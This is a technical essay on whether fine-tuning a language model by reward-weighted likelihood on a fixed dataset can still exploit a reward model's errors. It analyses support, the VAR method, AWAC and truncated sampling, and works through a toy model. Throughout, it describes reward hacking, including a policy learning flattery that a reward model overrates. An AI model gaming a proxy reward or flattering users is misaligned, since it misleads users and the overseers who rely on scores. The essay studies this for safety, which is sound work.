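# Whether a fixed dataset limits what a language model trained by weighted likelihood can produce

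## The training objective, the claim about it, and three meanings of support

Developers usually train a large language model first on a large body of text, then on a smaller collection of prompts and responses so that it answers the way they want. Some methods for the later stage use a fixed dataset of responses. A reward model, which is a second learned program, scores each response, and training gives more weight to those with high scores. The score is a proxy for the true reward, the quality people actually want, which experimenters measure with human judges or a trusted scorer. Reward models make mistakes, so training for a high score can produce a language model whose responses score well but are bad. One argument is that a fixed dataset prevents this, because reweighting can only move probability among responses already in the dataset. The reply is that neural networks generalize,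 so giving some responses more weight makes their features more likely, and those features can appear in new responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

### From tokens to a weighted objective

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a finite vocabulary. From the prompt and the tokens so far it computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The program draws one token, appends it, and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, as *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) sets out:

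$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution $\pi_\theta$ is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward. If each token in a ten-token response has probability 0.9, the whole response has probability of about 0.35.

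Supervised fine-tuning takes a dataset of prompts with responses worth copying and adjusts $\theta$ to raise the sum of their log-probabilities. Every response counts the same. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as reinforcement learning in which each dataset response has a fixed weight of 1. Weighted likelihood puts other numbers in that place:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i, y_i)\, \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad w(x_i, y_i) \ge 0$$

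(Some methods also use negative weights, which push a response's probability down and behave quite differently.)

The simplest weights come from filtering, which gives a response a weight of 1 if it passes some test and 0 otherwise. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward, where the reward is this 1 or 0. The bound gets looser as the policy moves away from whatever produced the data. Graded weights usually take the form $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. If two responses score 2 and 1, they receive 73% and 27% of the total weight with $\beta = 1$, and 88% and 12% with $\beta = 0.5$. A filter with a cut-off at 1.5 keeps only the better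 one. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for robots, exponentiates the advantage instead, which is the estimated long-run reward of an action minus the average for the situation. In work on robots, the situation, or state, corresponds to the prompt and the action corresponds to the response.

There is a second way to write the objective, and most of the dispute turns on it. For each prompt, let $W_x$ be the total weight of its responses, and let $q_w(y \mid x)$ be the share of that total which falls on $y$. This $q_w$ is the weighted data distribution. Substituting it into the sum gives

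$$J(\theta) = -\sum_x W_x \Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(q_w(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) + H\big(q_w(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$, is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The entropy $H$ does not depend on $\theta$. Maximizing weighted likelihood therefore means minimizing the KL divergence from the weighted data distribution to the policy, averaged over prompts in proportion to $W_x$. Nair and colleagues derive their own training step this way, and *SelfBC* (2024) makes the general point for imitation learning: weighted copying of a source amounts to plain copying of a reweighted source.

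If the policy could be any distribution, the optimum would be $q_w$, which gives zero probability to every response outside the dataset. A lookup table with a separate entry for each response reaches that optimum. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses such a table, in which an action's probability in a known state is its share of the actions recorded in that state, so unrecorded actions get zero probability.

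A neural network does not match $q_w$ exactly, and the objective penalizes how much probability the network places outside the dataset, but not where. Suppose the policy reproduces the proportions of $q_w$ but leaves a fraction $m$ of its probability outside the dataset. The divergence is then $-\log(1-m)$, about 0.051 for $m = 0.05$, whether that 5% lies on sensible paraphrases or on nonsense.

### The claim and the reply

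The claim comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from recorded data without further trials. Many offline methods learn a value function, an estimate of how good each action is, and then search for the action with the highest value. *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Residual Generative Modeling* (2021) explains that this search is biased toward actions that are outside the data and have overestimated values. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports a measurement of this on four datasets from simulated control tasks. The recorded actions averaged between 0.62 and 0.84 of the largest possible size, while the actions with the highest learned value averaged between 0.95 and 0.99. The search had therefore moved almost to the edge of the permitted range, where there was little or no data to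 train the value function.

Weighted likelihood contains no such search. In its strongest form the claim runs as follows.

1. The reward model enters training only through the weights.
2. The weights depend only on its scores for responses in the dataset.
3. So two reward models that agree on the dataset, and disagree as wildly as one likes everywhere else, give the same weights and the same gradient at every step. From the same starting point, with the same order of examples, they give the same final policy.
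4. So the reward model's errors on responses outside the dataset cannot steer the policy.

This argument is sound if the reward model stays fixed during training, and it needs no assumption about the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists advantage-weighted regression, a close relative of AWAC, among the methods that avoid evaluating arbitrary actions by learning only from those in the dataset. In *RLHF in an SFT Way*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) appeal to a limit on support in the case of language models. However, if the reward model scores a response in the dataset higher than its true reward warrants, the full error still goes into the weights.

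The reply can accept all four steps. It denies that a policy must fail to exploit the reward model's errors outside the dataset just because those errors did not influence its training. The same reward model scores the dataset and would score any other response. If it overrates a confident tone, it very likely does so both inside and outside the dataset, and its scores on the dataset are enough to give confident responses more weight in training. Two reward models that agree on the dataset yield the same policy, but that policy may exploit one and not the other. The real reward model and the policy both generalize to new responses through features, so the reward model is not an arbitrary choice among the functions that match its scores on the dataset.

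How the policy does this is a matter of calculus. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on a dataset response $y$ changes the log-probability of any other response $y'$, to any prompt $x'$, by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, w(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last two factors form a dot product, which is large when the same changes to the parameters would raise both responses. The formula applies even if $y'$ is not in the dataset. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an exact version for a response's first token, with an error term that shrinks with the square of the step size. In a lookup table, the entries for different prompts share no parameters, so a step on one prompt doesn't affect the others, but in a network nearly everything shares parameters. A doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics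 of Deep Learning* (2025), studies the consequences in image classifiers, where the prediction for a training example is pulled both toward the predictions for similar inputs and toward the example's own label. On hard examples, the influence of similar inputs appears first and the model memorizes the label later. A response outside the dataset has no label of its own, so its probability changes during training only because of similar examples and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one.

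Perhaps the reply's best argument is a simpler one, that people use language models on prompts that were not in the fine-tuning data. The dataset contains no responses to such a prompt, so the claim that training only moves probability among the responses in the data does not apply. The lookup table described above chooses uniformly at random in states it has no record of. A language model is useful because it does better than that, and its behavior on these prompts comes from generalization.

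Much the same happens within a single response. Once the policy draws a token that departs from every response in the dataset, the text so far is new, and the remaining tokens also come from generalization. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns of the same problem in sequences of actions. The usual error bounds of supervised learning do not cover inputs unlike the training data. A policy that reaches such inputs may keep making mistakes, so the total error can grow with the square of the sequence's length.

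### Three meanings of support

The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability. In discussions of fixed datasets, the word can mean any of at least three different sets, and a statement true of one can be false of another.

Suppose a developer asks an existing language model, the source, "How long should I boil an egg?" and records 100 responses as the dataset. Consider three possible responses. Response A, "About seven minutes for a soft yolk", has probability 0.2 under the source and is in the dataset. Response B, "Seven minutes, and what a wonderful question!", has probability 0.0004 and happens not to be in the dataset. Response C, the word "wonderful" repeated two hundred times, has a probability too small to matter. Suppose also that the reward model overrates warmth and would score C highest of the three.

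| Response | Sample support | Source support | Effective support of the source, threshold 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the plain answer | in | in | in |
| B, the flattering answer | out | in | in |
| C, the repeated word | out | in | out |

Sample support is the finite set of responses in the dataset. Source support is every response that the process behind the dataset could have produced. C belongs to it because a softmax gives positive probability to every finite response that the generation rules permit, as *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out. C would have been outside the source support if the source had been a group of cooks writing by hand, or a sampler that discards unlikely tokens. Effective support is the set of responses to which a distribution gives more than a stated small probability. It depends on the threshold (at 0.001, B drops out) and on whether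 the distribution is the source's or the trained policy's. An off-support response is outside whichever of these sets is under discussion.

Whether B appears in the sample depends on chance. A response with probability 0.0004 has about a 4% chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent draws. *Problem Space Transformations for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Behavioural Cloning* (2024) makes the corresponding distinction for robot states: a state missing from the dataset can still lie where the estimated density of the data is above a threshold, and such a state is easier to handle well than one below the threshold.

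The support arguments in the literature concern different columns of the table. The optimum $q_w$ lies inside the sample support. For source support, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) shows that an ideal policy proportional to the source's probabilities times an exponentiated value assigns zero probability to any action the source never takes. Qin and Springenberg explicitly assume that the source's support contains the policy's, which they need to rewrite expected reward as an average over recorded data. None of these arguments shows that a trained network stays inside the sample support. If the source has an ordinary softmax, staying inside the source support is no restriction, because that support contains C.

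Effective support can grow even under perfect reweighting. Wu and colleagues show this for pass-or-fail rewards. They apply their threshold to the total probability of correct answers to a question, but the same arithmetic applies to single responses. Suppose a tenth of the source's probability lies on responses that pass, and each passing response counts nine times as much as a failing one. The passing share rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so every passing response becomes five times as probable. If a faulty test passes B, then B's probability rises from 0.0004 to 0.002, and B enters the effective support at a threshold of 0.001. The exact support does not change. This calculation reweights the source's whole distribution. Training on a dataset of 100 responses without B would raise B's probability only through generalization.

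### Exploitation, and what to ask of each case

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as improving a proxy reward through shortcuts instead of solving the intended task. Reward-model exploitation is a version of this that an experimenter can check by comparing two averages before and after training. It has occurred if the policy's average score from the reward model rises while its average true reward stays level or falls. By this definition, one overrated response is not enough to count as exploitation, and neither is writing something absent from the dataset. Exploitation can also occur without leaving the dataset, since overrated responses inside it can be enough.

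The claim and the reply therefore run together several matters that an experiment can settle separately.

*Does the policy produce off-support responses?* For exact support, the answer is trivially yes, because a softmax policy can produce any response. The question becomes meaningful once we specify a support and a threshold, or count what the policy produces in a given number of samples.

*Does the training push it toward responses that the reward model overrates?* Off-support responses may be harmless paraphrases, or ordinary mistakes that the reward model would correctly score low, so their existence alone doesn't establish the reply. The dot product in the formula above must also be large for responses like B and C in particular. This depends on which features the highly weighted responses share.

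Online reinforcement learning continually scores the model's own responses and acts on the scores. In the standard objective, which *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) sets out, the program samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, partly to limit reward hacking. If C is ever sampled, its score makes it more likely to be sampled again. Training with fixed weights on a fixed dataset may raise C's probability as a side effect, but no step rewards C for its score. Scores can still affect new responses if, for instance, a developer uses the same reward model to pick the best of several outputs or to weight a second dataset sampled from the trained policy. A method can also score new actions when its policy update uses only recorded ones. In AWAC, which updates the policy this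 way, the network that supplies the advantages learns from targets that include its own estimate for an action sampled from the current policy. Nair and colleagues note that such estimates are inaccurate when the action lies outside the data and that the errors accumulate on a static dataset, which is why they keep the policy close to the data.

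## Variational Alignment with Re-weighting: the support argument stated for language models

Du and colleagues bring the support argument to language models with Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), a weighted likelihood method with exponential weights. Its derivation starts from the objective of online reinforcement learning, so readers can follow the argument from an exact optimum to a trained network.

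### From a penalized reward to a weighted loss

Written out, the online objective with its KL penalty is as follows, where the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Its optimum has a closed form, which Du and colleagues take from earlier work:

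$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To check the result, we solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$.

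Online methods approach $\pi^*$ by sampling from the current policy and scoring the samples. VAR fits a network to $\pi^*$ by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, which means maximizing the average of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses from $\pi^*$. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, so the derivation averages over responses from the reference policy instead and multiplies each by the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

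$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

This is weighted likelihood with the weight $\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$, which is always positive.

The derivation swaps the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. The order makes no difference for a policy that can match $\pi^*$ exactly, but it matters for a real network. The online objective contains $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, an average over the policy's own responses, which becomes large if the policy often produces responses that are nearly impossible under $\pi^*$. VAR uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, an average over responses from $\pi^*$, which becomes large if the policy assigns very low probability to one of them. VAR therefore lacks the online objective's direct penalty on responses that are very unlikely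 under $\pi^*$.

The sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response, so it needs an estimate. Du and colleagues divide the training data into small batches of $B=8$ prompts with their responses. For each prompt they score all eight responses, including the seven that belong to other prompts:

$$\hat Z(x_i)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x_i,y_j)}{\beta}\Big)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i)$$

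Variational Alignment with Re-weighting computes and stores the rewards before training, so each training step needs one extra pass through the reference model. On a model with 3 billion parameters, one epoch took about 37 minutes, compared with 28 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

This estimate slightly weakens the claim's second step, because the weights now also depend on the reward model's scores for mismatched pairs, such as a tax question answered with a cake recipe, and those scores may be quite wrong. The effect is limited because $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt. An error in it changes how much the prompt counts in training, but not the relative weights of its responses.

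The formula also has a problem if $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i)$ means the probability of the whole response. A response is usually far less probable after the wrong prompt, so the term with $j=i$ will often dominate the sum. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ then cancels, leaving a weight of roughly $B/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)$, which does not depend on the reward and is extremely large for a long response. A working implementation presumably rescales these probabilities, for example by averaging over tokens. Batch size hardly affected the results. The average over four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and reasoning was 67.5 with batches of 2, 68.3 with 4 and 68.4 with 8. Nair and colleagues got better results without a normalizing factor like this sum. On a simulated door-opening task, their robot hand succeeded in 95% of attempts when they left the factor out and in none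 when they estimated it.

### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

For the main experiment, Du and colleagues trained on OffsetBias, a dataset of 8,500 samples with preferred and rejected responses, designed to counter six common biases of reward models, including a bias toward long answers. The scores came from OffsetBiasRM, a reward model trained on the same dataset. Du and colleagues had first tried the training data that belongs with their test set, but the reward models for that data often scored a rejected response above the preferred one, and the method performed worse. Errors in scoring the dataset's own responses directly affect the weights, a weakness already acknowledged in the claim.

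The test set contained 8,200 conversations, some with requests for advice and some with attempts to provoke harmful answers. The comparison method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs and raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both methods started from pre-trained models, and OffsetBiasRM gave these average scores:

| Model | Test conversations | Before training | DPO | VAR |
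|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | helpfulness | 22.2 | 45.7 | 59.1 |
| | harmlessness | 37.0 | 45.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | helpfulness | 37.3 | 60.6 | 63.7 |
| | harmlessness | 38.7 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | helpfulness | 35.6 | 57.4 | 67.8 |
| | harmlessness | 39.3 | 55.8 | 64.2 |

The gap between VAR and DPO was usually smaller when both started from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, and on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model DPO scored slightly higher, 69.0 against 68.5 over all the conversations. VAR also came close to an online method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, scoring 67.3 against 68.2 on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each pass over the data took VAR 42 minutes and the online method nearly three hours.

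None of these scores can show whether VAR exploits the reward model, because OffsetBiasRM both supplied the weights and graded the results. Its score would rise with either real improvement or exploitation. GPT-4, used as a second judge, mostly agreed with it. Among Llama models that had already been through preference training, the 8-billion-parameter version won 71% of its comparisons after VAR and 49% after DPO. With 3 billion parameters, DPO did better on the harmlessness conversations, by 76% to 63%. But GPT-4 isn't fully independent, because both kinds of judge tend to favor longer answers, as Du and colleagues point out.

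Answer length is more informative. When asked how to look up how much gas a car can hold, a model trained with DPO gave a long answer that digressed into national limits on liquefied gas, and OffsetBiasRM scored it 60.75. The VAR model's answer, to check the manual or ask the manufacturer, scored 31.69. The reward model therefore still overrated length, at least in this case, and a policy could have exploited that. VAR's answers stayed about as long as those of the fine-tuned model it started from, while DPO's were roughly twice as long. This supports the claim, but only weakly tests it. OffsetBias tried to break the link between length and preference, so the responses with the largest weights may not have been especially long. In that case, little in the training signal would have led the policy to generalize toward longer answers.

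### An implicit constraint, and what it applies to

Du and colleagues state the support argument while explaining why their weights should be positive. With a negative weight, the loss can fall without limit as the response's probability goes to zero. Positive weights, they write, guarantee minima "bounded by the reference policy's support". This phrase combines a claim about the loss with a claim about the policy. Their appendix proves that the loss has a lower bound, since no term $-w\log\pi_\theta$ can be negative when $w$ is positive. The proof doesn't address the separate claim that the trained policy stays inside some set of responses.

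The idea was used earlier in robotics, where Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal introduced reward-weighted regression in 2007. Each round samples actions from the current policy and fits a new policy to them, with weights that grow exponentially with the reward that followed. Because each round draws new samples, the policy isn't limited to a fixed dataset. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) keeps older data in use and replaces the reward with the advantage $A$. It derives the weights by maximizing the policy's improvement over $\mu$, the policy that collected the data, while keeping the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$ below a limit $\epsilon$. The solution is proportional to $\mu\exp(A/\beta)$. Replacing $\mu$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the advantage with the reward gives VAR's target. For static datasets, the paper argues that the method has less trouble with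 actions outside the data because the policy always trains on observed actions.

Nair and colleagues call the constraint in AWAC "implicit" because it does not require a separate model of the data-collecting policy. Earlier offline methods trained such a model and used it to keep the new policy close to the data-collecting one. AWAC instead solves the constrained problem analytically, then fits a network to the solution by weighted likelihood on recorded actions.

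The analytic solution $\pi^*$ satisfies the constraint, but the network fitted to it may not. Suppose $\mu$ never takes a certain action and the fitted policy takes it 1% of the time. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\mu)$ is infinite, and the policy violates the constraint for every $\epsilon$. Yet if the policy matches the target's proportions on all other actions, the divergence that the fitting minimizes is only $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01. An inequality in the appendix to AWAC shows that a small $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$ implies a small $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, provided the policy gives every action some minimum probability. The support argument needs the opposite implication, which the 1% example shows to be false.

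### The exact case

For a policy that can set every probability separately, the claim is a theorem with a short proof. Take one prompt, and let $q_i$ be the probability of the dataset's response $y_i$ under the weighted data distribution, with every $q_i$ positive and repeated responses merged. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy gives to $y_i$. Since $\log z\le z-1$ for every positive $z$,

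$$\sum_i q_i\log p_i-\sum_i q_i\log q_i=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}\;\le\;\sum_i q_i\Big(\frac{p_i}{q_i}-1\Big)=\sum_i p_i-1\;\le\;0$$

The objective $\sum_i q_i\log p_i$ therefore cannot exceed its value at $p_i=q_i$, and it reaches that value only if every $p_i$ equals $q_i$. The probabilities of the dataset's responses then sum to 1, so every other response has probability zero.

Du and colleagues derive the same proportions with Lagrange multipliers. Rewards of 100 and 99 give the same split as scores of 2 and 1, since only the difference matters. Their calculation requires the probabilities of the listed responses to sum to one, so it assumes that no other response has any probability. They also state, as a theorem in their appendix, that the loss is smallest when all the probability is on the response with the largest weight. This is true only if the prompt has a single response.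 With the two responses above, the 99-point response would have probability zero and the loss would be infinite.

*Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) examines the case where each state in the data comes with exactly one recorded action. The optimal policy then gives that action probability one, whatever its weight. In a language model, a response with a terrible score would be copied as faithfully as an excellent one, because the data contains no other response to the same prompt that could take probability from it. The paper tests this on a small game in which the player sees a row of bits, gains a point for turning a 0 into a 1 and loses one for the reverse. With many bits, the same state almost never recurs. Advantage-weighted regression began to do worse at 8 bits and at 20 to 30 bits hardly managed to turn a single 0, while a variant that considers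 several actions for each state did well even at 30 bits. A network could have learned the game's simple rule by comparing highly and poorly weighted actions across similar states, but in this small experiment it mostly didn't, which is evidence that a network can behave rather like a lookup table.

Kozakowski and colleagues add that the theorem describes practice only if the network is large enough, and trains for long enough, to memorize the data. VAR's second experiment shows why this matters for language models. Du and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from a dataset with four responses to each and kept only the response with the best average rating from GPT-4. With one response per prompt, the reward weights have no effect on the exact optimum. Any effect they had in that experiment came from changing how strongly each prompt influenced the parameters that all prompts share.

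### What the reference policy rules out

The exact theorem is about the support of the sample, but Du and colleagues' sentence is about the support of the reference policy. That policy is a softmax model, which gives every possible output a nonzero probability, so its strict support includes all of them.

What the reference policy does limit is how much more probable a response can become. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so $Z(x)\ge\exp(\bar r/\beta)$, where $\bar r$ is the reference policy's average score on the prompt. It follows that

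$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\bar r}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose a worthless response has probability $10^{-12}$ under the reference policy and the reward model scores it 5 points above average. With $\beta=1$, it can become at most 148 times as probable, so its probability remains negligible. With $\beta=0.1$, the limit on the ratio is about $5\times10^{21}$, which is too large to prevent this response from becoming likely. The safety of the optimum depends on $\beta$ and the size of the reward model's errors, not on the support.

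The inequality also shows that $\pi^*$ is exposed to the reward model's errors outside the dataset. Its formula contains the score of every possible response, so it makes each overrated response more probable than its true reward would justify. Weighted likelihood training avoids these errors by replacing the average over the reference policy with a finite list of responses, so a closer approximation to $\pi^*$ would bring them back.

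In the helpfulness experiment, the training responses came from OffsetBias, not from the reference policy. If $\mu$ now stands for the process that produced those responses, then weighting them by $\exp(r/\beta)$ gives a target proportional to $\mu\exp(r/\beta)$, even with unlimited data. Aiming at $\pi^*$ would require also multiplying each weight by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, and $\mu$ is generally unknown. Without this correction, the reference policy affects training only through the estimate of $Z(x)$ and, if the trained model starts as a copy of it, through the starting point. Any limit that support places on the ideal result therefore comes from the support of $\mu$, not that of the reference policy.

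### How much probability lies outside the dataset

A network's distance from the weighted data distribution limits how much probability it can place outside the dataset. Let $S$ be the set of dataset responses to a prompt, $q$ the weighted data distribution, and $m$ the probability that the policy gives to everything outside $S$. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_{y\in S}q(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\;\le\;\log\sum_{y\in S}\pi_\theta(y)=\log(1-m)$$

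If the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ nats, then $m\le 1-\exp(-\varepsilon)$. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, so a response with probability $\exp(-1)$, about 0.37, has a negative log-probability of one nat. The same bound holds for averages over prompts because $1-\exp(-\varepsilon)$ is concave in $\varepsilon$.

At 0.01 nats the policy can put at most 1% of its probability outside the dataset. At 0.1 nats it is 9.5%, at 1 nat 63% and at 5 nats 99.3%. For a multiple-choice answer of one token, a fit within 0.01 nats is quite possible and the claim nearly holds. Long responses are another matter, because the divergence adds up over tokens. Take a prompt with one response of 200 tokens, and suppose that the trained policy fits it with an average loss of 1 nat per token. The total is 200 nats, and the probability that the policy reproduces the response is $\exp(-200)$. In this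 example the bound holds with equality, so all the remaining probability really does lie outside the dataset. A closer fit changes the picture only when it comes near to memorization:

| Average loss per token | Typical probability of each token | Probability of repeating all 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.37 | $1.4\times10^{-87}$ |
| 0.1 nats | 0.905 | $2\times10^{-9}$ |
| 0.01 nats | 0.990 | 0.14 |
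| 0.001 nats | 0.999 | 0.82 |

More responses per prompt don't help much. Even if all 8,500 samples in OffsetBias answered the same prompt, at 1 nat per token their combined probability would be around $10^{-83}$. Almost every response that such a policy produces is a new string, on training prompts as well as others. Most of these strings may be good paraphrases, but the idea that reweighting only moves probability among the recorded responses describes a negligible part of the policy's output.

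Longer training would close the gap for the training prompts, but the model would then reproduce its training data. In the experiment with 10,000 prompts, Du and colleagues trained for two passes. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, suggest why short training leaves probability spread out. A model often sees each text only once, so every training step uses new text, and the loss on a word goes to infinity as its predicted probability goes to zero. To keep the loss low, the model must therefore give some probability to words that seem unlikely.

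### Truncated decoding

Strict support does become a restriction if the program that generates text never draws improbable tokens. Du and colleagues tested their models this way, using a temperature of 0.8, which sharpens the softmax toward the likelier tokens, and two rules for cutting off the tail. Top-k sampling, with $k=50$, keeps the 50 most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling, with $p=0.9$, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. All other tokens get probability zero, and the program scales up the probabilities of the kept tokens so that they sum to one.

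Hewitt and colleagues explain why truncation improves text. They treat a language model's prediction for the next word as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one, which training adds as a hedge. They acknowledge that this is an idealization. In this view, truncation is "desmoothing", an attempt to recover the words that the true distribution allows. They illustrate the danger of the uniform part with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. Once the program draws a word that never followed those four in the training data, the model has no useful statistics for the new context, and the text soon turns to nonsense. A small tail is enough to cause this in a long response. If bad tokens have 1% of the probability at each step, 87% of 200-token responses will contain at least one.

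Truncation probably prevents response C (the word "wonderful" repeated two hundred times) in the boiled-egg example. "Wonderful" is unlikely to be among the leading candidates for the first word of an answer about eggs, so the program can't start the response.

But truncation aims to recover the support of the true distribution of text, which is much larger than any dataset. Hewitt and colleagues count the ability to put "home" where the training data had "house" among the strengths of neural models, and a good truncation rule keeps such substitutions. Even if only two tokens survive at each of 200 steps, there are about $10^{60}$ possible responses. The rules also apply to single tokens rather than whole responses, so the model can still produce Response B, the flattering answer with a total probability of 0.0004, if each of its tokens survives truncation at its own step.

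The cut-off also depends on the trained policy. Suppose that before training, a flattering word has probability 0.02 at some step and the words ranked above it have a total probability of 0.92. Top-p sampling with $p=0.9$ excludes it. If training on highly weighted friendly responses raises its probability to 0.06 and lowers the total above it to 0.88, top-p sampling includes the word and rescales its probability to about 0.064, or about one in sixteen draws at that step.

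## A small model solved by hand: how reweighting raises a combination the data never contained

Whether a flattering phrase survives truncation depends on how much training has raised its probability in contexts where the data contained no flattery. We can calculate this increase exactly for a model with only two features.

Suppose a response either flatters the user (F) or doesn't, and either confidently cites a source (C) or doesn't. The dataset has equal numbers of responses with flattery only, with a citation only and with neither, but none with both. The reward model gives one point per feature. The true reward is the same for the three kinds in the dataset, but a response with both features has a true reward of −1 where the reward model would give 2, perhaps because flattered readers don't check the citation. Exponential weights with $\beta = 1/\log 3$, about 0.91, triple with each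 point, so the three kinds in the dataset have weights of 3, 3 and 1.

### Two policies fitted to the same weights

A lookup table copies the weighted proportions, 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, and never produces the combination. Its mean score and true reward both rise from 0.667 to 0.857.

Now take a policy that treats the features as independent. It flatters with probability $p$ and cites with probability $c$, whether or not it has flattered. Its weighted log-likelihood splits into a part for each feature:

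$$3\log\big[p(1-c)\big]+3\log\big[(1-p)c\big]+\log\big[(1-p)(1-c)\big]=\big[3\log p+4\log(1-p)\big]+\big[3\log c+4\log(1-c)\big]$$

Each bracket is largest when its feature has probability 3/7, so both features occur together with probability $(3/7)^2 = 9/49$. With equal weights, each feature has probability 1/3 and the combination has probability 1/9.

| Policy | Neither | F only | C only | Both | Mean score | True reward |
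|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, equal weights | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Lookup table, weights 3, 3, 1 | 14.3% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 0 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Independent features, equal weights | 44.4% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Independent features, weights 3, 3, 1 | 32.7% | 24.5% | 24.5% | 18.4% | 0.857 | 0.306 |
| Independent features, limit of large weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
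| Direct maximization of the reward model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 2 | −1 |

When the policy models the two features as independent, reweighting raises the score and lowers the true reward. This is reward-model exploitation, even though no training response had both features. Most of the loss in true reward comes from imitation alone, since the independent policy trained with equal weights already has only half the true reward of its training data. Reweighting lowers it by only a further 0.027.

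Reweighting lowers the policy's true reward only if the combination is bad enough. If the combination's true reward is $v$, the policy's true reward changes by $(20+32v)/441$, which is negative only when $v$ is below −0.625. At $v=0$, the reward model still overrates the combination by two points and the policy still produces more of it, but the policy's true reward rises by 0.045.

Stronger weights make little difference. If each single-feature response has weight $w$ and each plain one has weight 1, both probabilities equal $w/(2w+1)$, which approaches 1/2 as $w$ grows. The combination's probability then approaches 25%, the score approaches 1, and the true reward approaches 0.25.

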